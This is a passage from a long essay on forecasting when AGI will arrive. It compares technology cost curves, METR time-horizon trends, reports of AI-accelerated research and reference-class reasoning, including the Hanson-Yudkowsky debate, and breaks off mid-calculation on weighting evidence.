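Under this rule, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the unit cost by the same percentage. For batteries, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* puts the cut at 28% per doubling, which makes the exponent *w* about 0.47.

Under Moore's law, costs fall over time regardless of spending, while under Wright's law they fall because people make more, so a government can speed up progress by buying, and a collapse in demand would slow it. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because production of an improving technology usually grows at a steady rate. Battery production, for example, has grown by about 60% a year, or two thirds of a doubling. Wright's law then predicts that batteries get about 20% cheaper every year, a steady decline that also fits Moore's law. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out this overlap decades ago.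 For AI, the two laws would give different forecasts if investment stopped growing.

### Testing the laws on old data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six laws of technological progress on 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. They tested each law by hindcasting, which means fitting it to the data available at a past date and checking its forecasts against later years. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. The choice of law mattered about a tenth as much as the choice of technology, because some technologies improve much less regularly than others.

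In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) turned Moore's law into a forecast with error bars. From 66 technologies, they kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The table converts some of their average rates into yearly percentages.

| Technology | Years of data | Average change in cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% |
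| Solar panels | 34 | −10% |
| Beer in Japan | 18 | −3% |
| Crude oil (dropped) | 23 | +1% |
| Nuclear electricity (dropped) | 20 | +14% |

In their model, the logarithm of the cost moves by a steady amount each year, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The shocks accumulate. If a shortage makes solar panels expensive this year, the model expects next year's price to fall from the new, higher level, and does not expect it to return to the old line. A forecaster estimates μ from the last *m* yearly changes and projects it *τ* years ahead. If the shocks are independent and have a typical size *K*, the variance of the forecast error is

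K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The *τ* in the brackets is the accumulated effect of future shocks. The *τ²/m* comes from error in the estimated rate, which repeats every year, so its contribution grows with the square of the forecast distance. With five years of data, the sum in the brackets is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the sum, so it is about three times as large for the longer forecast. With twenty years of data, the sum for the twenty-year forecast drops to 40.

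Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 hindcasts up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon, as the formula predicts, but were larger than it predicts if shocks are independent. Years of fast improvement tended to follow one another, and ignoring this made the predicted squared errors about half the size of the actual ones.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how much allowing for correlated shocks widens the uncertainty. Over 33 years, panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 15%. The model forecasts a fall of 1.7 in the log of the price by 2030, 17 years after the last data point. If the shocks were independent, the forecast would have a standard error of about 0.76, and the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 would be only about 1%. With correlated shocks, the standard error is about 1.03 and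 the chance is 5%, the figure Farmer and Lafond published.

How Farmer and Lafond selected their 53 technologies matters when applying these results to AI. They chose them by looking at each complete record, so a technology that improved quickly and then got worse could have dropped out before the test began. They report that removing various parts of the data made little difference to the results. But Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, stress that the improving technologies are a select group, since the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly flat after inflation. Carbon capture equipment, for example, has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use.

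AI has been improving quickly for years, so a forecaster need not worry that it will turn out like coal, which has barely improved. Hindcasts are fairly reassuring about whether AI will keep improving quickly. Farmer and Lafond found that breaks in past trends were too small and too rare to spoil the forecasts. They saw no significant bias up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this. They also tested only costs, whereas the time horizon measures performance.

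### Experts who bet against the curve

Forecasters who distrust a steep curve usually adjust it with expert judgment. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested whether this helps. They compared expert forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with forecasts made by applying Moore's and Wright's laws to the data available at the time. The experts' ranges were too narrow and contained the true cost much less often than the ranges from the laws. The median forecasts from the laws were also closer for five of the six technologies.

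Experts and extrapolation formulas both underestimated progress in five of the six cases. Farmer and Lafond found that extrapolation slightly overestimated progress at long range, so a forecaster can't assume it always errs in one direction. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the institute of one of the researchers, no forecast looked more than ten years ahead, and the technologies were related, with climate policy advancing many of them at once. Meng and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that formulas generally beat experts.

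Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters not following a measured curve. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from energy models of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but the cost actually fell 15% a year. Over the decade, that made systems 80% cheaper, compared with 23% under the average projection. The modellers presented these figures as projections rather than forecasts, but governments used them to plan.

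The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made a similar mistake in forecasting solar installations. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a well-known graph of the agency's outlooks. Each new outlook started from the latest, higher figure for yearly installations and projected that installations would stay flat. The IEA still seems to do this. Its 2025 outlook expected the world to add an average of 540 gigawatts a year until 2035, according to pv magazine, partly because grids would struggle to absorb more. The world passed that average in the year the outlook came out, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*.

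Part of the problem was that many modellers assumed a floor below which costs could never fall. Way and colleagues found no evidence for such floors, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them. Social pressure may also have contributed. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that fast.

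People also remember solar because its cost curve held. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Experts were too pessimistic about solar and too optimistic about nuclear, and each technology's own cost record would have been a better guide.

### How a curve ends

No technology improves exponentially for ever. The usual model of how growth ends is the S-curve, which starts out looking exponential, bends in the middle and levels off at a ceiling. In its simplest form,

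Y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* the growth rate and *t₀* the year in which the curve is halfway up. Forecasters would like to fit this to the early data and read off the ceiling, but the early data hardly depend on it.

Early data on a logistic curve may not show where the curve will level off. For example, one curve might have a ceiling of 10,000, a growth rate of 0.3 and a midpoint in year 0, while another has the same growth rate, a ceiling of 20,000 and a midpoint 2.3 years later. Fifteen years before the first midpoint, both are at about 110. Five years before it, when the lower curve has covered 18% of its rise, they are at about 1,820 and 2,010, a gap about the size of an ordinary year's noise. By year 15, the first has levelled off near 9,900 and the second is close to 19,600.

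*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) simulated thousands of noisy S-curves with known ceilings and fitted each from only its early part. The estimated ceilings were too low on average, and could remain so even when the fit used 30% of the curve. A low ceiling is hard to notice because the fitting procedure compensates by raising the growth rate and moving the midpoint earlier, so the curve still fits the data. The estimated growth rate is still about right. Wagenvoort suggests that this bias may explain Amara's law, the saying that people underestimate the long-run effects of technology.

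An S-curve fit that shows AI progress about to flatten deserves little weight, but that doesn't mean the ceiling is high. Wagenvoort's simulations assume an S-curve with a particular kind of noise, and the method for correcting the bias in such fits fails if the noise is different. Even a sounder method leaves enormous uncertainty. Wagenvoort's forecast for solar electricity in 2050 has a median of 80 petawatt-hours a year and a 90% range from 13 to 470.

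A long exponential trend may consist of many S-curves. *The real cost of sequencing*, an article on gene sequencing, describes Moore's law as a series of chip-making methods that each improved, levelled off and gave way to another. One XPT team expected AI to slow down because earlier machine-learning methods had reached their limits. If progress works as it did in chips, the end of one method is weak evidence about the overall trend, which stops only when no successor is ready. Fusion's triple product, for example, stalled when nobody had built the next machine. A forecaster who expects AI to stall needs a comparable reason, such as a shortage of money, electricity or new ideas.

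### The curves that AI follows

METR measures an AI system's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then giving the system the same tasks. Systems succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to find the task length at which a system succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs, and the system may need only minutes. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every four months from 2024.

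Two other curves help drive this one. Developers spend more each year on computing power for their largest training runs, and algorithmic progress works like a price curve, reducing the computing power, and so the cost, needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's interactive model extends both trends to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaced some of the model's inputs with forecasts from XPT participants.

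| Input or result | Epoch AI | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

The superforecasters' entire range for algorithmic progress is below Epoch AI's, and their highest estimate for spending growth is a third of Epoch AI's lowest. Hadshar found that spending growth was the biggest cause of the difference in dates, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Epoch AI had access to research published after the tournament closed, which explains some of the gap.

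The XPT's question about algorithms used the same image-recognition record that Davidson used. That record shows a 44-fold gain from 2012 to 2019, or 1.7 times a year. The teams knew about this rate, but it is above the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024 to 2030. One team extrapolated it and got a 9,768-fold gain by 2030. Another objected that such rates are "very hard to sustain" and usually revert to the mean. A third wrote that base rates did not help much.

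Reference classes help if the base rate comes from other measured curves. The technologies Farmer and Lafond studied each improved at roughly its own rate and did not drift toward a common average. The superforecasters also had a better argument, which was that nobody was adding new entries to the public table the question relied on, so recorded progress could stop while real progress continued. Their answers may have been sensible for that question and still far too low as a view of AI.

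Several teams said that training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million and that easy money was running out. Their median forecast for the largest training run of 2024 was $35 million, although Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost $60 million. They were right that growth in spending must end. Starting from $60 million, spending would reach $1 trillion in 15 years if it grew by 91% a year, or in 33 years at 34%. A forecaster can estimate the ceiling on spending from the size of the economy, but nobody knows the ceiling for algorithms.

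Even with the superforecasters' slow inputs, Epoch AI's model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they gave only 3.8% when asked directly in the XPT's survey. Hadshar warns that the model does not summarize their views. Part of the gap comes from their definition, which required explosive economic growth. But the superforecasters evidently also doubted that enough computing would produce such a system, and measuring computing trends cannot settle that question.

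### From a curve to a date

Suppose a forecaster starts from the 3.1 hours at 80% success that the Forecasting Research Institute reported for May 2026, and decides that AGI requires a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 3.1) = 5.75

which takes 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 40 months if it doubles every seven. The month-long horizon then arrives in April 2028 or September 2029. Each further tenfold increase in the required length takes 3.3 more doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower.

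| Required time horizon | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| A working life (80,000 hours) | 14.7 | March 2031 | November 2034 |

Someone who thinks AGI must handle a whole career's work expects it only three to five years later than someone who thinks a month's work is enough, because exponential growth closes even large gaps quickly.

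Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough error range. They found that faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks, with the size of the shocks, *K*, equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A seven-month doubling time is a logarithmic rate of about 1.19 a year, so *K* would be about 0.92. With six years of data and correlated shocks, the chance of a month-long horizon is about 9% by the end of 2027, 50% by September 2029 and 81% by the end of 2032. AI's rate is higher than any in their data, so this calculation extrapolates beyond the range they tested, but it still shows why a single date from a trend line is misleading.

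Neither calculation covers the largest uncertainty, which is where AGI lies on the curve, if it lies there at all. People who forecast solar prices seldom face this problem, because any drop in price makes panels more useful and the forecast needs no threshold. When they do need one, they can use the known price of a competing technology. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival source of power that costs a third as much as solar did in 2013 and never gets cheaper. If the cost of solar falls 10% a year, it should match the rival's after 11 years.

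No one has established how long a task AI must be able to complete to count as AGI. One forecaster might accept a month, because managers already split long projects into month-long pieces. Another might reply that the hard part of a long project is noticing in the eighth month that the plan from the first was wrong. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, while LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation. If horizons for nursing management or contract law lag behind those for programming, the arrival of AGI depends on a curve that nobody has measured. An 80% success rate would also be too low for most professional jobs, though an employer can check the work or run the system again.

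A forecaster can handle this by spreading probability over several thresholds and reserving some for the possibility that no time horizon on these tasks amounts to AGI. The table's dates then apply only to the rest. Someone who gives that possibility 50% cannot reach a 50% chance of AGI from the curve alone, however fast it rises.

### Faster progress at one company

All of these calculations assume a constant rate, but AI may now be speeding up AI research. The best evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which Lifland and colleagues used in their forecast. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data.

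Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% range was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

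Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident the company did not get this speed-up just by using more computing power. METR attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

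If growth in the time horizon sped up as much as the index did, a four-month doubling time would shrink to about two months, and the month-long horizon would arrive in May 2027 instead of April 2028. The figure for all developers gives September 2027. The lowest estimate gives February 2028, and the highest gives January 2027.

Lifland and colleagues asked when AI would take over AI research, which they defined as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI systems and fire all its human researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. They estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and extended several measures from there.

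| What Lifland and colleagues extended | Date for replacing human researchers |
| --- | --- |
| AI's skill at choosing worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| The effect of AI on software research for each point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
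| Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method gives a later date if the model must also match the much smaller speed-up of 1.2 that they estimate for May 2026. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a stricter standard than LEAP's AGI. Less than three months earlier, the member with the earliest dates did not expect a 50% chance of AI replacing human researchers until 2029. All the new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

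The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them start from METR's estimate or from data about the same company over the same few months. If that evidence is misleading, those methods will all be wrong. The staff estimates are partly independent, and they give the latest date.

The new rate also has a very short record. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the bracketed term for a forecast one year ahead is 1.17 with six years of data, but 2 with only one. Estimating the rate from a single year therefore adds as much uncertainty as all the shocks in the coming year. However, nearly all the forecasters who assumed in early 2025 that the previous speed-up would fade by half gave forecasts that were too low.

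Lifland and colleagues' own model is another reason for caution. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. Such a surprise can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. They concluded that it was mainly the model, and kept the runs that fitted the measurement. A more cautious forecaster would allow for both possibilities and choose dates between the old and new ones. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they admit that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main result.

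Computing is a precedent for a technology that speeds up its own improvement, since engineers have long used computers to design better ones. Farmer and Lafond mention studies that found faster-than-exponential progress in computing over long periods. That acceleration was mild enough that assuming a constant rate of improvement worked well for up to fifty years. But people still decided what to build, and Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace them.

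The competing rates soon give very different forecasts. Starting from a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives about 22 hours at the end of 2027, a four-month one gives about 95, and one of about two months gives roughly 2,000, a full working year. METR may not be able to measure a horizon that long, since it was already running short of hard enough tasks early in 2026, and timing people on year-long projects takes at least a year.

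## Choosing between reference classes and combining them

Counting years of failed research gives AGI a 3% to 12% chance of arriving by 2036, depending on how easy the problem looked at the start. Extending the trend in METR's time horizon suggests that AI will probably complete month-long software tasks by 2030. Neither calculation determines how much weight a forecaster should give it.

### One case in many classes

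The logician John Venn described what philosophers now call the reference class problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so a doctor who goes by the statistics could advise him either way.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, state it exactly. Let *F* be the outcome, and let *S₁* and *S₂* be two classes that both contain the case. The problem arises when neither class lies wholly inside the other and

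Pr(F | S₁) ≠ Pr(F | S₂)

Both rates can be correct, and nothing in probability theory picks one of them for the single case.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Venn's patient, that would be English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira. The advice fails when the narrowest class is empty, as Roth and Tolbert show with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of 1,000 people in the audience, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% going by the whole audience, 10% going by the Scouts and 33% going by the Canadians. (Read strictly, these figures settle the matter by accident. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, so if only ten people paid, one of them was both, and that must be Alfred. The puzzle needs at least eleven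 payers.)

Like Alfred, AGI belongs to several reference classes. It is a promised technology, a goal of long research and the possible endpoint of a measured trend. There are no past AGIs to use as a reference class.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects other interpretations of probability as well as the frequency interpretation. People who treat a probability as personal confidence can avoid choosing a class only by allowing any level of confidence, which gives a forecaster no guidance. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees, and argues that the real question is which objective facts should constrain a person's confidence.

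Roth and Tolbert think the problem eases when someone makes many predictions. Suppose two hospital models disagree about 2,000 patients, with one giving each a 10% chance of readmission and the other 30%. If the hospital finds that 600 come back, the first model was wrong about that group and its makers can correct it. Two models therefore can't disagree widely about many patients and remain equally well supported. The arrival of AGI is a single event, so forecasters have no group of outcomes to count.

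### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The best-known argument about reference classes for AI took place on blogs in 2008 between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky's institute collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson opened in June with *Outside View of Singularity*. He observed that most writing on a future leap in machine intelligence imagined in detail how it would happen, a method that quickly accumulates errors. He relied instead on his record of past growth transitions, from animal brains to industry, and expected another within about a century. He also thought that pioneers had gained less with each transition, partly because information spread more easily, so he doubted that one AI in a basement would take over the world. He warned readers to expect excuses for treating AI as an exception, like the excuses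 people had made for dot-com companies.

In November Hanson added a comparison with Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in the early 1960s that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But the tools never made the team dramatically more productive, even at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson asked why a small group of self-improving AIs should do better. One team isn't enough to set a base rate, but it is a rare precedent for the feedback that Lifland and colleagues now expect in AI research.

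Yudkowsky replied by sorting problems into three kinds. When every part is precisely predictable, as with the path of a Moon rocket, people can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen before. When a case resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be optimistic, past outcomes predict better than imagining the case in detail. When the underlying causes change, he thought both methods fail and the best anyone can do is reason about the causes and draw rough conclusions when the evidence strongly favors one side, an approach he called the weak inside view.

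Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, a trend produced by human engineers thinking at human speed. If minds a million times faster took over their work, he expected progress to speed up, though he couldn't say by how much. He didn't object to extending the curve a few years while people still did the engineering. In the comments on his *The Weak Inside View*, a reader objected that computers already did more of the design work with each generation of chips, yet the doubling time had not shortened, because each generation was also harder to design. Yudkowsky didn't know how to take the disagreement further. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is early, limited evidence for his view.

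The two then argued about what makes things similar. Hanson thought similarity depends on the purpose. A hammer resembles a mask to someone decorating a wall, but not to someone packing a toolbox. He took his categories from research on economic growth because thousands of researchers had tried them on many cases, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out many of his own. Yudkowsky answered that putting farming and self-improving AI in one category assumes most of the conclusion. Someone can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it killed other people, or from what a chemical in it does to nerves and muscles. The second method works even if nobody has drunk hemlock before.

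Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether a single AI would go suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson was less confident that the past growth pattern would continue than his warning about excuses suggests. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern broke, Hanson put the chance of that at a quarter to a half.

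Events since 2008 have favoured neither of them completely. Hanson guessed that researchers would copy human brains in software before anyone built a general AI directly, and he accepted the view of most older AI researchers that building one directly would take many decades. Instead, developers made rapid progress by training large models on data, and nobody has copied a human brain. But progress so far has followed fairly steady measured trends at several competing companies, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to one AI suddenly taking over.

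### Reference class tennis

*"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) criticises arguments over which reference class AI belongs to as "reference class tennis". Hanson put AI with past growth transitions, while another blogger put it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by that blogger's count had always been wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the change from natural selection to human design, and conclude that people who expect the future to resemble the past will look absurdly cautious. Whatever happens, someone in the argument can say afterwards that AI resembled the class they chose.

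He accepted the outside view where the evidence for it was strong. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Past shoppers are a good guide to the next one because they are as similar to the next one as they are to each other. The same isn't true of farming, animal brains and self-improving AI.

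Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He thought inside and outside views differ only by degree, depending on how well grounded the forecaster's categories are. Yudkowsky proposed listing the underlying events without their labels and asking how much they imply. This works well on the classes forecasters use for AGI. The list for "promised technologies that came late" is one energy source and some cars, and the list for "AI winters" is two slumps.

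### The trouble with the phrase "outside view"

Kokotajlo reviewed the Good Judgment Project's results in 2019 and recommended using the outside view much more. Two years later, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, he asked people to stop using the phrase. He had heard them apply it to extending a trend, deferring to a crowd, averaging several methods, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. He roughly estimated that only one use in five involved a reference class. His lists of outside views and inside views both included Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive.

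Evidence from psychology and forecasting tournaments supports reference classes, but other methods that go by the same name get credibility from it too. One example is correcting for bias. Kahneman and Tversky's method uses past outcomes to set the size of the correction. Someone who thinks AI enthusiasts are biased and moves a date ten years later on a hunch has no such data, and may also have ignored biases in the other direction. The XPT teams who discounted experts' dates because experts are optimistic were mostly doing this.

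Kokotajlo still wanted people to use reference classes, and cited Davidson's four as a proper example. He asked only that forecasters name their method. He also rejected the argument that people must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen AGI arrive. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if AGI had arrived many times before.

### Whether AGI is a special case

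Some people who follow AI closely think that AGI has no reference class but that benchmarks do. AI has gone from low to nearly perfect scores on many tests, so a forecaster can use the spread of times this took to predict progress on a new test. Because there are many benchmarks, forecasters can also find and correct their errors. But earlier tests are a good guide only while the same causes drive progress. If AI takes over most AI research, scores may rise faster than any earlier benchmark would suggest.

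One objection is that people who abandon the base rate whenever a case seems special are making the mistake Kahneman wanted planners to avoid, since nearly every planner can find something unusual about a project. *The Outside View isn't magic* separates two kinds of error in a planner's estimate, which are leaving out a cause of delay and being optimistic by habit. People usually fix omissions with experience, but they seldom lose a bias just by seeing more data.

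AGI forecasters can partly check for habitual bias because they know how earlier AI forecasts turned out. No AGI project has been finished, so they can't compare finished projects to find causes their forecasts leave out. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's confidence in a date, but it doesn't show that any particular reference class gives the right date.

A claim that AI is an exception deserves more weight when the person making it names the feature that makes AI different, estimates how much that feature changes the rate, and looks for past cases that share it. For example, forecasters can check the claim that AI will speed up its own development because the record of computing offers a precedent, whereas the claim that AI is unprecedented is too vague to check.

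Even long discussion may not settle which comparison is apt. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as the loss of large mammals after humans reached most continents. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but neither changed its views much. At the end, the median forecast of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried.

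The two groups agreed closely on when AI would become powerful. They gave median probabilities of 90% and 88% that it would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Their comparisons affected their forecasts of what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

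### Five tests for a reference class

A forecaster can't prove that a class is the right one, but can check it for common defects.

- **Same event.** The past cases should date the event that the forecaster is asking about.
- **Chosen blind.** Whoever picked the cases should have done so without regard to how they turned out.
- **Enough cases.** Twenty cases with one common cause may count as only one or two.
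- **Shared causes.** Whatever made the past cases fast or slow should also affect AI.
- **Held-out cases.** Someone should have tested the class's forecasts on cases left out of it, as hindcasts do.

The table applies these tests to each of the eight sets of past cases.

| Past cases | Same event | Chosen blind | Enough cases | Shared causes | Held-out cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
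| Earlier predictions of human-level AI | Yes, but they show only how often predictions fail | Surveys yes, famous predictions no | No, a few circles made most of them | Partly | Impossible before AGI |
| Years of unsuccessful research | Yes | Yes, apart from the start date | 70 failures, no success | Doubtful, since research accumulates | Impossible before AGI |
| Technologies that came late | Partly | No | No | Some | No |
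| Diffusion lags | Only for economic effects | Partly, omitting countries still without the technology | Yes for adoption, no for productivity | Partly, since software spreads faster | No |
| Economic growth rates | Only for economic effects | Yes, they use the whole record | No, two or three transitions | Disputed | Mixed: Hanson's rates did better than his dates |
| Technologists' forecasts | No, they measure forecasters' errors | Yes for the scored lists | Yes | Partly | Only loosely |
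| AI milestones | No, mostly exams and contests | Yes for surveys and tournaments | Fewer than the lists suggest | Yes | Poor: errors balanced after 2016, then ran one way |
| Measured curves | No, they date a cost or a score | Mostly | Yes, 53 technologies | Yes, while people do the research | Yes, over 6,000 hindcasts |

No reference class passes every test. The two that directly concern human-level AI contain no successes, so nobody can check their forecasts of its arrival. Measured curves have by far the best forecasting record, but deciding which score amounts to AGI takes an inside view, so a forecaster who puts most of the weight on curves also relies on an inside view.

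The tests help set the weights. A forecaster dating the first AGI can leave out diffusion lags and growth rates. The class of technologies that came late deserves little weight until someone assembles a list that isn't cherry-picked. Technologists' forecasts and AI milestones are more useful for widening or shifting the range of dates from another class than for supplying a date.

### Averaging the classes

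Suppose that three classes give AGI a 5%, 15% and 70% chance by some date, and that the forecaster gives them weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The simplest combination is a weighted average:

0.4 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.3 × 70% = 27.5%

The other common method works with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The forecaster raises each class's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

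(0.05/0.95)^0.4 × (0.15/0.85)^0.3 × (0.70/0.30)^0.3 = 0.236

This is the weighted geometric mean of odds. Converting it back gives 0.236/1.236, or about 19%.

The right method depends on what the weights mean. If exactly one class is the correct guide, and each weight is the chance that its class is the one, the laws of probability require the weighted average. The chance of AGI is then the first class's weight times its 5%, plus the matching terms for the others. The geometric mean of odds suits combining forecasts from people who hold different evidence about the same question. It gives them the same answer whether they pool their forecasts before or after learning a new fact whose strength they agree on, and in large collections of forecasts it has usually scored slightly better than the average. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging with the example of a listener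 who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and can't tell whom to trust. The average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

Reference classes for AGI are mostly rival ideas about which past process AI resembles, so the average is a better default than the geometric mean. The two differ most when one class gives an extreme probability. If the 5% in the example were 0.1%, the average would fall only from 27.5% to about 25%, but the geometric mean would fall from 19% to under 5%. If one class gave exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero regardless of the others. Modern growth rates imply a probability close to zero for explosive growth, and a forecaster who is unsure whether they apply shouldn't let them decide the answer alone.

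The weights usually matter more than the method, as the table shows for the same three classes.

| Weight on 5% | Weight on 15% | Weight on 70% | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 14.5% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 27.5% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 40.5% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 52.5% | 49% |

Moving a tenth of the weight from the lowest class to the highest adds 6.5 percentage points to the average. Two reasonable people could easily differ by three tenths, which would put their averages about 20 points apart even if they agreed on every base rate.

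Overlapping reference classes can distort a forecaster's weights. Earlier predictions of AI and technologists' forecasts in general both mainly give reason to distrust experts, so a forecaster who assigns each class a weight of 0.2 has given that one idea a weight of 0.4, perhaps without meaning to.

A forecaster should also keep some weight for the possibility that no class applies, as Hanson did when he allowed a probability of a quarter to a half that his growth pattern would fail. If this reserve gets 0.3 and the three classes share the other 0.7 in their old proportions, the classes contribute 19 percentage points. The reserve adds 0 to 30 points, depending on what the forecaster expects from reasoning about AI directly, so the total could be from 19% to 49%.

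Forecasters who want a date should average the reference classes' probabilities for each year and take the date from the combined distribution. If one class implies AGI around 2030 and another implies around 2100, averaging the dates gives 2065, a year that is unlikely under both classes.

### Letting evidence change the weights

When new evidence arrives, a forecaster can update the weights as Davidson did, multiplying each class's weight by the probability of that evidence under the class, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. This multiplies the odds between any two classes by the ratio of those probabilities.

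Suppose that in September 2025 a forecaster had asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem within a year. The class behind the 5% forecast for AGI gives this 2%, the class behind the 15% gives it 6%, and the class behind the 70% gives it 30%. Only the 6% has a source, since it is roughly what the median expert on LEAP implied. The proof arrived in September 2026, so the calculation runs as follows:

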